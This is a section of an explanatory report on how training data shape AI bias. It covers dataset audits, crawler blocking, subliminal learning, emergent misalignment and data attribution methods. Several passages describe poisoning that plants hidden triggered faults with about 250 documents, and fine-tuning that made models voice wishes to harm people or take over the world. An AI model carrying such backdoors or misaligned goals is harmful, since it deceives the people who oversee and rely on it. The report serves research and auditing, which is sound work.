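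Restricted datasets were more varied, covering an average of 3.4 kinds of task and drawing on 4.2 sources, compared with 1.7 and 1.6 for datasets open to commercial use. AI models had generated 45% of the restricted datasets and 13% of the open ones. A firm that respects licences therefore has less variety to choose from. The choice was also narrowing, because 61% of the datasets released in 2023 carried a restriction, up from an average of 20% in earlier years.

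To measure whose languages the datasets contain, the initiative gave each country *k* a score:

S_k = Σ_l (p_kl × n_l)

Here *p_kl* is the share of the country's people who speak language *l*, and *n_l* is the number of datasets that include it. Suppose 90% of a country's people speak a language found in 10 datasets, and 20% speak English, found in 1,000. The country scores 9 + 200 = 209, almost all of it from a language that most of its people don't speak. Although this measure favors countries where some people speak English, most of Africa, Asia and South America still scored low, and English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest. The score doesn't measure who wrote the text. Mahari and colleagues believe most of the text came from North American and European creators and websites, even when the language is spoken elsewhere, but they found this difficult to measure precisely.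 Encyclopedias, mainly Wikipedia, were a source for 22% of the datasets, and social media for 16%.

They expect models trained on these datasets to work less well for people outside the West. This is plausible, but they did not test any models.

The initiative later applied its tracing to other media in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), which cites speech collections dating back to 1990.

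### Which websites let AI crawlers in

Fine-tuning datasets are small compared with the text used for pre-training. Developers collect that text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages, but compliance is voluntary.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), another of the initiative's audits, examined how these requests had changed on 14,000 web domains. The domains came from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three open datasets filtered from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. About 4,000 were the largest sources of text in the three datasets, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. The Wayback Machine, a web page archive, supplied versions of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

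In mid-2023, about 1% of the text in the three datasets came from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7%. Among the largest sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20 and 33% in a year, and among news sites in that group it rose from 3% to almost 45%. Terms of service restrict even more of the text, with 45 to 55% coming from sites whose terms limit its use in some way.

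These totals overstate the opposition to any single developer, because a site counted as restricted if it blocked just one crawler. Among C4's largest sources, sites supplying 26% of the text blocked OpenAI, while sites supplying 4% blocked Meta. The owners of 4.5% of sites tried to block Anthropic but listed crawler names it does not recognise as its own, leaving its actual crawler, ClaudeBot, unblocked. Longpre and colleagues expect that if dataset makers respect the blocks, their datasets will shift towards older text and away from news and forums.

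Blocking AI crawlers could also tilt the remaining data towards less reliable sources. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

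A site's server can also refuse a crawler outright, and here the difference between reputable and misinformation sites was less consistent. When the researchers visited sites under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them. Under the name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The gap in what crawlers can collect may therefore be smaller than the gap in robots.txt restrictions. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues couldn't check this because they did not examine any training data.

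In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) first compared 3,668 news outlets and found that 58% of politically neutral ones blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 20% of left-leaning and 4% of right-leaning outlets. They then classified about 15,000 websites by the party registration of the Twitter users who had shared them. By this measure, about 7% of sites at both the left and right extremes blocked GPTBot, compared with 18.5% of sites with a mixed audience. The evidence that partisan sites are more open to crawling than moderate ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that right-leaning sites are more open than left-leaning ones.

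Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, an English dataset filtered from Common Crawl. Text from news outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% of the total to 0.26%. Text from highly partisan sites grew, but it is unclear by how much. In one passage they report an increase from 27.7% to 31.0% of the text, a relative rise of 12%, but in the discussion they report rises of 55% for the left and 44% for the right over a different period. They don't claim that blocking caused these changes. They also considered whether the withdrawal of good sources would make FineWeb less educational, but the share of text that a scoring model rated as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

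A widely publicised American report makes a stronger claim. In February 2026, PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) announced that the largest source of training data is "structurally skewed along ideological and factual lines". According to BriefGlance's *AI's Hidden Bias* (2026), the research covered 27 crawlers and 153 American news and political sites. Sites with very low factual accuracy were about 90% accessible to the crawlers, and those with high accuracy less than 50%. These figures describe access to a small group of sites, so they don't establish what any training dataset contains. The report also adds less support than it seems to, because all three studies of news sites took their reliability ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, and any skew in those ratings would affect all three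 results.

Publishers that block AI crawlers can still end up in training data. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allow OpenAI's crawler but block other AI crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this exception to licensing deals. The resulting skew in training data may therefore differ between developers.

Governments can also influence which text is available. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, Waight, Yang and colleagues summarise a *Nature* study on why a model may answer the same political question differently in two languages. They attribute part of the difference to the social and political conditions in which people produce the training text.

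### Hateful captions and "criminal" faces

The best-known content audits are of LAION, a family of open datasets that pair web images with their alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs and LAION-2B-en about 2.3 billion, all in English. Their makers took pairs from Common Crawl and kept only those with a high enough similarity score from CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares images with text.

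*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a larger dataset contains proportionally more hate. The researchers ran 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B-en through a program that detects racism and misogyny. The program scores each caption from 0 to 1 for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech, and the researchers counted captions that scored above 0.5 on any of the three. The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en. The paper cautiously reports an increase of nearly 12%, comparing the top of the first estimate's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. At the higher rate, LAION-2B-en would contain about eight million such captions.

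The increase is statistically solid, but dataset size may not be the cause. The comparison covered only two datasets, and the makers had also relaxed the CLIP filter, lowering the required similarity from 0.30 to 0.28, which Birhane and colleagues acknowledge as a possible explanation. The detection program is also imperfect. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a caption claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call ordinary political rhetoric.

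LAION's safety filter examines only the images. Among the image-caption pairs it rated as safe, 0.24% had captions that were probably hateful, including descriptions of sexual violence against women beside harmless pictures. Cleaning such a dataset therefore requires checking the text as well.

Later researchers have looked at more than captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) notes that most earlier audits covered only a subset or the text, and annotates the entire dataset, including its images. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines which groups of people appear in the image-text pairs that a CLIP filter keeps.

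In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested how 14 models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B-en classify people. They used photographs of 597 volunteers with self-reported race and gender, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. The models had to choose the best of eight captions for each photograph: "a photo of a human being", or the same phrase with "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". They hardly ever chose the animal captions. The table gives the percentage of men they labelled as criminals, first for the models trained on LAION-400M and then for those trained on LAION-2B-en.

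| Model | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 89 → 49 | 84 → 38 | 63 → 27 | 42 → 10 |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 99 → 80 | 98 → 51 | 89 → 33 | 89 → 10 |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 12 → 77 | 2 → 71 | 8 → 61 | 0 → 29 |

With more data, the large model labelled far more men as criminals, and the small models labelled fewer. A falling rate doesn't necessarily mean less bias. ViT-B-32 labelled fewer people as criminals in every group, but the gap between Black and white men grew from 10 percentage points to 46.

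An earlier preprint, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), reported that the tendency to associate Black men with the criminal label rose fivefold as the dataset grew. The later results support that claim only for the large model. Even for that model, the numbers depend heavily on the test, which offered seven offensive captions and one neutral one. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or a differently worded caption could easily reverse the results, and that batch size and the length of training probably mattered too. They also did not trace the "criminal" labels to particular captions in the data. The audits show more hateful text in the larger dataset and worse behaviour in one kind of model trained on it, but only a controlled training experiment could establish that the text caused the behaviour.

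### Why closed datasets attract less criticism

LAION-400M began as an open substitute for the private collection of 400 million image-text pairs that OpenAI used to train CLIP. According to Birhane and colleagues (2024), CLIP gave offensive labels to roughly 14% of photographs of Black people in OpenAI's own bias test. Because CLIP's training data is private, outsiders can't search it for the cause.

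Openness therefore exposes a dataset to criticism that a private one escapes. LAION withdrew LAION-5B, the larger set that includes LAION-2B-en, in December 2023, after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. Private datasets collected from the same web could contain as many such images, and nobody outside the companies would know. Judging datasets by their published scandals rewards secrecy, and developers seem to be aware of this. Mahari and colleagues name scrutiny over copyright as one reason developers have become less willing to acknowledge their sources. Birhane and colleagues still argue for open access, since they could not have done their audit without it.

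Audits of open data provide some evidence about closed models, since many developers start from the same web pages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that text derived from Common Crawl made up over 80% of the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Meta's first Llama (2023). But for the closed models most people use today, outsiders generally don't know which pages the developer kept, how much weight it gave them, or what later training changed. A skew in Common Crawl could have grown or disappeared by the time such a model reaches a hiring vendor.

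Researchers may also lack the computing power to inspect a published dataset properly. LAION-2B-en takes up 6.2 terabytes, and Birhane and colleagues could check less than 1% of its captions with the computers they had.

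## Training experiments on how data shape a model's bias

To find out whether training data cause a model's bias, researchers either measure some feature of the data and check whether it predicts what the model does, or change the data, retrain the model and compare the results. Changing the data gives better evidence about causes but costs more, so most such experiments use small models or short fine-tuning runs.

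### How closely image models follow their data

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used AI classifiers to find about 200 million people in the dataset's pictures and label their apparent gender. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", it then took the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women.

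They compared these shares with the behaviour of two kinds of model. They measured whether CLIP rated each word as more similar to pictures of women or of men. They also generated up to 100 usable pictures per word with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and counted the women. The shares in the data explained 57 to 71% of the variation between words in CLIP's bias, depending on the test photographs, and about 64% in Stable Diffusion's.

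This is a strong link for such a simple count, but it doesn't mean that the data caused about two thirds of the bias. The percentages describe how well the data predict which words lean towards women and which towards men. These percentages would stay the same if a model generated 10 percentage points fewer women for every word. The researchers also didn't retrain any models, and they assumed that the larger LAION collection behind Stable Diffusion resembled LAION-400M.

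The study's results on race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared alongside people who weren't white. In the data, Black people appeared 51% more often than expected in pictures whose captions used crime-related words, and Middle Eastern people appeared about three times as often as expected. The study could not determine how much of this pattern the models had learned.

Models sometimes seem to exaggerate the bias in their data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with its training pictures. They measured amplification as

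A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where T is the percentage of women in the training pictures for an occupation and G the percentage in the generated ones. In their example, women make up 25% of engineers in the training pictures but 10% in the generated ones, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

Most of this apparent amplification came from a mismatch between captions and requests. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, and captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. A user who asks for "a mechanic" leaves gender out, so the relevant training pictures are those whose captions also omit it. Women make up a smaller share of those pictures than of all the mechanic pictures. The amplification shrank as Seshadri and colleagues made the comparison fairer.

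| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the requests | 6.76 |
| Only captions worded like the requests that don't state a gender | 4.35 |
| Any caption, with the same captions used as requests | 0.68 |

The last figure makes the model look better than it is, because many of those captions specify the gender to draw. Among captions that don't, the figure was 2.05 points. Still, the model mostly reproduced its data. Someone who knew only that 25% of the pictured engineers were women would have predicted the wrong result, because the result depended on which captions went with which pictures.

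Counting how often a group appears can also mislead because it misses associations in the data from which a model may learn stereotypes. *BiasIG* (2026), a test of eight image generators, found that they followed stereotypes. Scarcity alone would instead make a group that is rare in the data rare in generated pictures of every kind. *BiasIG* attributes the stereotypes to associations in the training data, but this is an inference because the test examined only the models' outputs.

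### A reweighting example

Shen and colleagues argue that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, but they offer no experiment to support this. The claim matters in law because the EU AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative". A small calculation can test the claim.

Suppose a vendor has 900 records from group A and 100 from group B, each labelled suitable or unsuitable for a job. In each group, 60% of the people are actually suitable. The labels are right for group A, but the scoring sheet penalised career gaps, so 20 suitable people in group B are labelled unsuitable and only 40% of the group appears suitable.

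Training normally minimises the average error over all records, which lets group A dominate. The vendor therefore gives each record from group B a weight of nine:

L = (1/1800) × (Σ_A ℓ_i + 9 × Σ_B ℓ_i)

Here ℓ_i is the model's error on record *i*. Each group now has a total weight of 900. If the model gave everyone the same estimate, the weights would move that estimate from 58%, close to group A's figure, to 50%, halfway between the groups. The weights can therefore stop a model from fitting the larger group at the expense of the smaller one.

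The weights add no information about group B, however. The effective number of records in a weighted group is (Σw)² / Σw², which for group B is 900² / (100 × 81) = 100. With 100 records, the standard error of an estimated share of 40% is 4.9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 900 real records. For a pattern that both groups share, weighting reduces the effective number of records from 1,000 to 1,800² / 9,000 = 360.

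The weights don't correct the labels either. The estimate for group B is still 40% instead of 60%, and the 20 wrong labels now count as 180. Collecting 800 more records scored with the same sheet would reduce the random error but not the 20-point gap. A well-known American health-care algorithm had a similar problem after its makers trained it to predict the cost of care as a stand-in for illness.

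The example supports both halves of the claim. If group B makes up 10% of applicants, the original sample was representative, but a model trained on it would still underrate group B. A weighted, unrepresentative version might serve both groups well if the labels were correct. Representative data can still help, but a reader who knows only the group totals can't tell these cases apart. Shen and colleagues add that developers can apply weights while preparing the data or within the training algorithm, and that no transparency requirement covers the algorithm.

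### Preferences that pass through lists of numbers

A careful reader of the hiring vendor's fictional CVs might notice that the older applicants all sound tired. But training data can also carry a preference that no reader would notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

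1. The researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love owls.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. A program throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second copy of the same base model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student, trained on lists from a teacher without the instruction.

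The student often picks up the teacher's preference. The effect was especially strong when van der Weijden and colleagues tested preferences for politicians. After training on 10,000 number lists from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student.

They also trained a simple classifier to tell a biased teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance, so it could barely detect the bias. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) offers a partial explanation from experiments on very small models. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one, preserving only how often the teacher typically used each number, 40 to 92% of the effect remained. A slight excess of some numbers can be enough to pass on a bias, and it would look harmless to anyone reading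 the lists.

The effect is not universal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral 8B, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on the lists meant to promote them.

Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model for transfer to occur, and most later results agree. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. After training on lists from a cat-loving OLMo, Qwen named cats in 1.2% of its answers, down from 2.0%. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same limit for letter counting. Students were trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions. A student with the teacher's base model became better at counting letters, while one built on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Nemotron could learn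 the skill, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

However, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer even between different base models. They also discuss a variant in which the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers. This variant's effects transfer more readily between models, but people can often find traces of the teacher's preference in the answers.

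The effect of training data also depends on the training settings. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The add-on's "rank" limits how much it can change the model's behavior. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the most subliminal learning at medium ranks and none when they trained the whole model. They concluded that LoRA was responsible. Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern depended on using the same learning rate, or step size, for every rank. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks had the strongest effect.

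After training on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student model with the smallest add-on named cats 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference. Whether a dataset is harmless can therefore depend on how a developer trains on it.

In another result from Nief and colleagues, one student model named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the standing instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% without any instructions. Someone who tested a model under different instructions from those its users encounter could therefore miss a learned preference.

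A preference can even pass through the selection of existing text. Feng and colleagues tested a method that starts with an ordinary dataset of questions, each with a preferred answer r⁺ and a rejected answer r⁻. A model scores every pair by

w = [log π(r⁺ | p, s) − log π(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log π(r⁺ | p) − log π(r⁻ | p)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to an answer, *p* is the question and *s* is the instruction to love owls. If the preferred answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the instruction and six times as likely with it, then w = log 6 − log 2, or about 1.1. The researchers kept the highest-scoring pairs and trained a student on them. Under suitable settings, the student developed a liking for owls, although the scoring model had not written any of the text.

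If the model that wrote the fictional CVs shares a base model with the hiring tool, a hidden preference could pass between them in a similar way. It is unknown whether this happens with age bias. The experiments mostly concern favourite animals, though *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found transfer for facial attributes in models that interpret images.

### Narrow training data with broad effects

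Unlike the data in subliminal learning, which look unrelated to the behaviour, the data that cause emergent misalignment are visibly faulty, but their effects spread much further than the fault. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, to answer programming requests with code that had security holes. The models' answers to unrelated questions then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world.

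According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the comparison datasets of secure code and of insecure code presented as educational material did not have this effect. An inspector who counted security holes would therefore have found them in both a harmful dataset and a harmless one, which differed in the context given for the code.

How often the effect appears depends on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight questions they had picked for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein's own tests, which included prompts about discrimination, confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Of 12 open models, only two showed it consistently, both very large.

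Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In five of the seven runs where misalignment appeared, a copy saved before that point had already learned at least 90% of the coding task. The same dataset could therefore produce an acceptable model or a misaligned one, depending on when training stopped.

Other studies suggest that the wording of the data and the starting model also matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice and then seemed to cure it with 40 examples of safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer, and the rapid cure largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned its answers would be afterward. The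 kind of misalignment varies too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites findings that insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice leads to directly harmful recommendations. It describes the cause as contested.

The evidence shows that a narrow dataset can have broad effects, but it isn't enough to predict which datasets will have them. A vendor that fine-tunes a model on job applications should therefore also test it on other tasks.

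### A few hundred documents among billions of words

Deliberate tampering can be even harder to see in a description of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added a small number of altered documents to the training data of models of different sizes. The documents taught the models a fault that appeared only under a particular condition. About 250 documents were enough for every model size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (model weights), although the largest models had over 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

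For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. This share would round to zero in a published summary that lists sources by percentage, and the documents could belong to an unremarkable category such as web pages. If the dataset had 260 million documents, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including any of the 250. Ordinary tests of the model could also miss the fault, because it appears only when the condition is met.

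The near-constant number applies to a narrow, hidden fault, not to every kind of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's general ability to predict clean text worsens as the share of corrupted text grows. Later training can also weaken the effects of tampering, as Souly and colleagues found when they continued training on clean data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that after training to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of a slant planted in its data, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

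A developer who suspects tampering needs records of individual documents, including their source, collection date and cryptographic hash, to trace a suspicious website's pages to the models trained on them.

### What to record besides composition

For the hiring tool, a record that could help someone explain a biased result would need at least these entries in addition to the number of applicants in each group:

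| Part of the record | What the vendor should write down |
|---|---|
| Weights | The weight of each group or source, the real number of records behind it, and whether the weighting happened in the data or the training algorithm |
| Filtering | The rules, what they removed, and any model that selected examples, with its instructions |
| Labels | The quantity that the labels stand for, the scoring sheet, and the results of any check against a better measure |
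| Synthetic data | The exact model that wrote them, its base model, its standing instructions and the prompts |
| Training run | The base model, the method and settings, the order of the data and the point at which training stopped |

When the vendor generates synthetic data, it should save the instructions it used. In the owl experiment, the instruction to love owls never appeared in the number lists, so someone who received only the lists would have no practical way to recover it.

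## Tracing a model's output back to its training data

A complete record of a model's training data doesn't show which examples led to a particular output. Suppose the hiring tool explains the applicant's low score with the sentence "She may struggle to adapt to a fast-paced store". The vendor could search its data for similar sentences, but those may not have affected this output, and examples with quite different wording may have caused it. Identifying the examples that caused it depends on what the model would have done if it had been trained on different data.

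### Finding the same words

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory that publishes the training data of its OLMo language models, built a search tool called OLMoTrace. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool compares an answer with all 3.2 billion documents used to train the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, which contain 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

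1. The program finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long and unusual. An answer of 450 tokens keeps 23 of them.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch, and merges any overlaps.
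4. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, by how well they match the user's question and the model's answer.

Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so Ai2 sorted the training data in advance. Its index lists every position in the text, ordered alphabetically by the words that follow. To find the longest match for a passage, the program looks up where the passage would fall in that order. The longest match is always at the start of one of the two neighbouring entries. In a test on 98 conversations, a search took 4.46 seconds on average.

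Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output or as evidence that the output is true. In one of their examples, OLMo calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, and the same line of arithmetic appeared in its training data. The model may have memorised that line, or it may have learned to do such calculations from thousands of other examples.

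The lack of a match doesn't rule a document out either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs whose variables the researchers had renamed. Every new name interrupted the match, so on snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly each method ranked the true source. Exact search would also miss paraphrases and the number lists behind subliminal learning.

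### Estimating what one example contributed

The most direct way to find out whether an example caused an output is to remove it, retrain the model and see what changes. For the vendor's 200,000 applications, that would take 200,000 training runs. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from statistics, estimate the result without retraining. They calculate what would happen if one example counted slightly more:

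I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

- θ stands for the weights of the trained model.
- z is the training example, and z_test is the output under investigation.
- L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on an example.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the rate at which the error changes as each weight changes.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the average training error itself changes as the weights change. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
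- The raised ᵀ means that the two lists on either side of H⁻¹ combine into a single number.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that a positive result means giving *z* more weight would increase the error on *z_test*, so the example harms that prediction. A negative result means the example helps. Removing one of *n* examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the estimated effect of removal is −I/n.

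A simple example is a model with a single weight, θ, that learns the mean of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Its error on a number *z* is L = ½(θ − z)², and the average error is lowest at θ = 5. The gradient for 8 is then 5 − 8 = −3, and H is 1. The influence of 8 on θ is −H⁻¹∇L = 3, so counting 8 more heavily raises the mean. Removing 8 changes its weight in the average error by −1/4, so the estimated change in the mean is −0.75. The mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4, so the true change is −1. The estimate is too small because it divides the shift of 3 among four numbers when only three remain. With 200,000 numbers, the difference would be negligible.

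The full formula estimates the effect on a prediction. The gradient for the number 2 is 5 − 2 = 3, so the influence of 8 on the error at 2 is −(3 × 1 × −3) = 9. Removing 8 should therefore reduce that error by 9/4, or 2.25. The error actually falls from 4.5 to 2, a reduction of 2.5.

### Shortcuts for large models

A model with 7 billion weights would have a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) notes that the work of inverting it grows with the cube of the model's size, which makes inversion infeasible. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where the error is lowest and curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate these assumptions.

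One widely used shortcut is to compress the gradients. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) did this in *TRAK*, which Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, set out step by step. After training a model, the researcher calculates a gradient for every example and multiplies it by a random matrix, which shrinks it from perhaps billions of numbers to a few thousand. Gradients that pointed in similar directions before the compression mostly still do. The score of training example *i* for an output *z* is then

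τ_i = g(z)ᵀ (Σ_j g_j g_jᵀ)⁻¹ g_i (1 − p_i)

where *g* is a compressed gradient and *p_i* is the model's confidence in the right answer for example *i*. The sum in the middle replaces the Hessian. With gradients of 4,000 numbers it has only 16 million entries, which an ordinary computer can invert. Finally, the researcher repeats the procedure with other models and averages the scores. Jain and colleagues used 100 models, each trained on half the data.

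According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), treating the model as linear causes substantial error but still lets TRAK separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too far can remove that ability. The analysis covers models with fewer weights than training examples, so it may not carry over to large language models.

Later methods make different compromises. TrackStar also compresses gradients but corrects them with statistics from both the training data and the outputs being traced. K-FAC and its refinement EK-FAC approximate the Hessian one network layer at a time. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) avoids computing a separate gradient for each training example by adjusting the model towards and away from an output, then comparing the two versions' errors on the training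 data.

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single output with a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as "evil". The simplest version of the method measures how strongly each training example activates that direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds.

### How often the methods find the right data

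In early tests on image models, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for small networks but often wrong for deep ones. The errors may come partly from the tests themselves, which Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues re-examined in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023). Training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data will differ, and this difference can easily hide the effect of removing one example. Most recent tests therefore check whether a method can find a group of examples that the researchers know to be relevant.

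*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for tracing a model's output to its training data and found that no method was best at every task. In one test, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones and scored how well each method found them, with 1 as a perfect score. Using a small Llama model, the attribution method LESS scored 0.70, while WildGuard, a ready-made classifier for harmful text, scored 0.83. When the researchers added polite refusals of toxic requests to the harmless data, LESS fell to 0.48 because it confused the refusals with the toxic examples they resembled, while WildGuard stayed at 0.82. Attribution did better at tracing facts. After the researchers altered names in the documents to defeat keyword matching, a method that compares gradients ranked 58% of the relevant documents in its top 50, compared with 24% for BM25,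 a keyword-matching method.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so it could have learned each fact only from the documents they wrote. When each fact appeared in one document, the attribution method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. When each appeared in fifty, it found fewer than 10%, and almost none once there were irrelevant documents phrased like the question. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search worked well throughout, partly because the invented names were distinctive.

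Yu and colleagues traced the failure to two causes. The methods average their scores over a whole document, although only a few tokens contain the fact. The usual gradient also includes a factor of 1 − p, where p is the model's confidence in a token, so a token predicted with 99% confidence gets only 1% of the weight it would have without that factor. When the researchers removed the factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

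Removing the factor also improved tracing for real facts. When Yu and colleagues deleted the documents that standard TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model, its accuracy on those facts fell by 8%. When they used the corrected ranking instead, it fell by 40%. Some of the tracing methods' inaccuracy therefore comes from details that researchers can fix.

Tracing is harder when the cause is spread over many examples. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. For cases that only the full model got right, they checked what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed set. The share was up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts.

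The other sentences may still have been relevant. For facts from Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names involved, for example Paris but not France. When the researchers removed every sentence that linked the two names, and many that mentioned just one, accuracy on such facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The models seem to have derived many answers from indirect evidence. A list of ten sentences can't represent that kind of cause, and Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such lists could lead to unwarranted blame or unfair payments to rights holders.

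### Removing the data behind a bias

To investigate a bias, researchers replace the error on one output with a measure of the bias. *Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (2023) estimates how removing a training example would change the model's weights, then multiplies that by the rate at which the bias changes with the weights to estimate the example's effect on the bias. The vendor could measure how far the tool's scores differ between CVs identical except for age, and then look for the applications in the training data that widen the gap.

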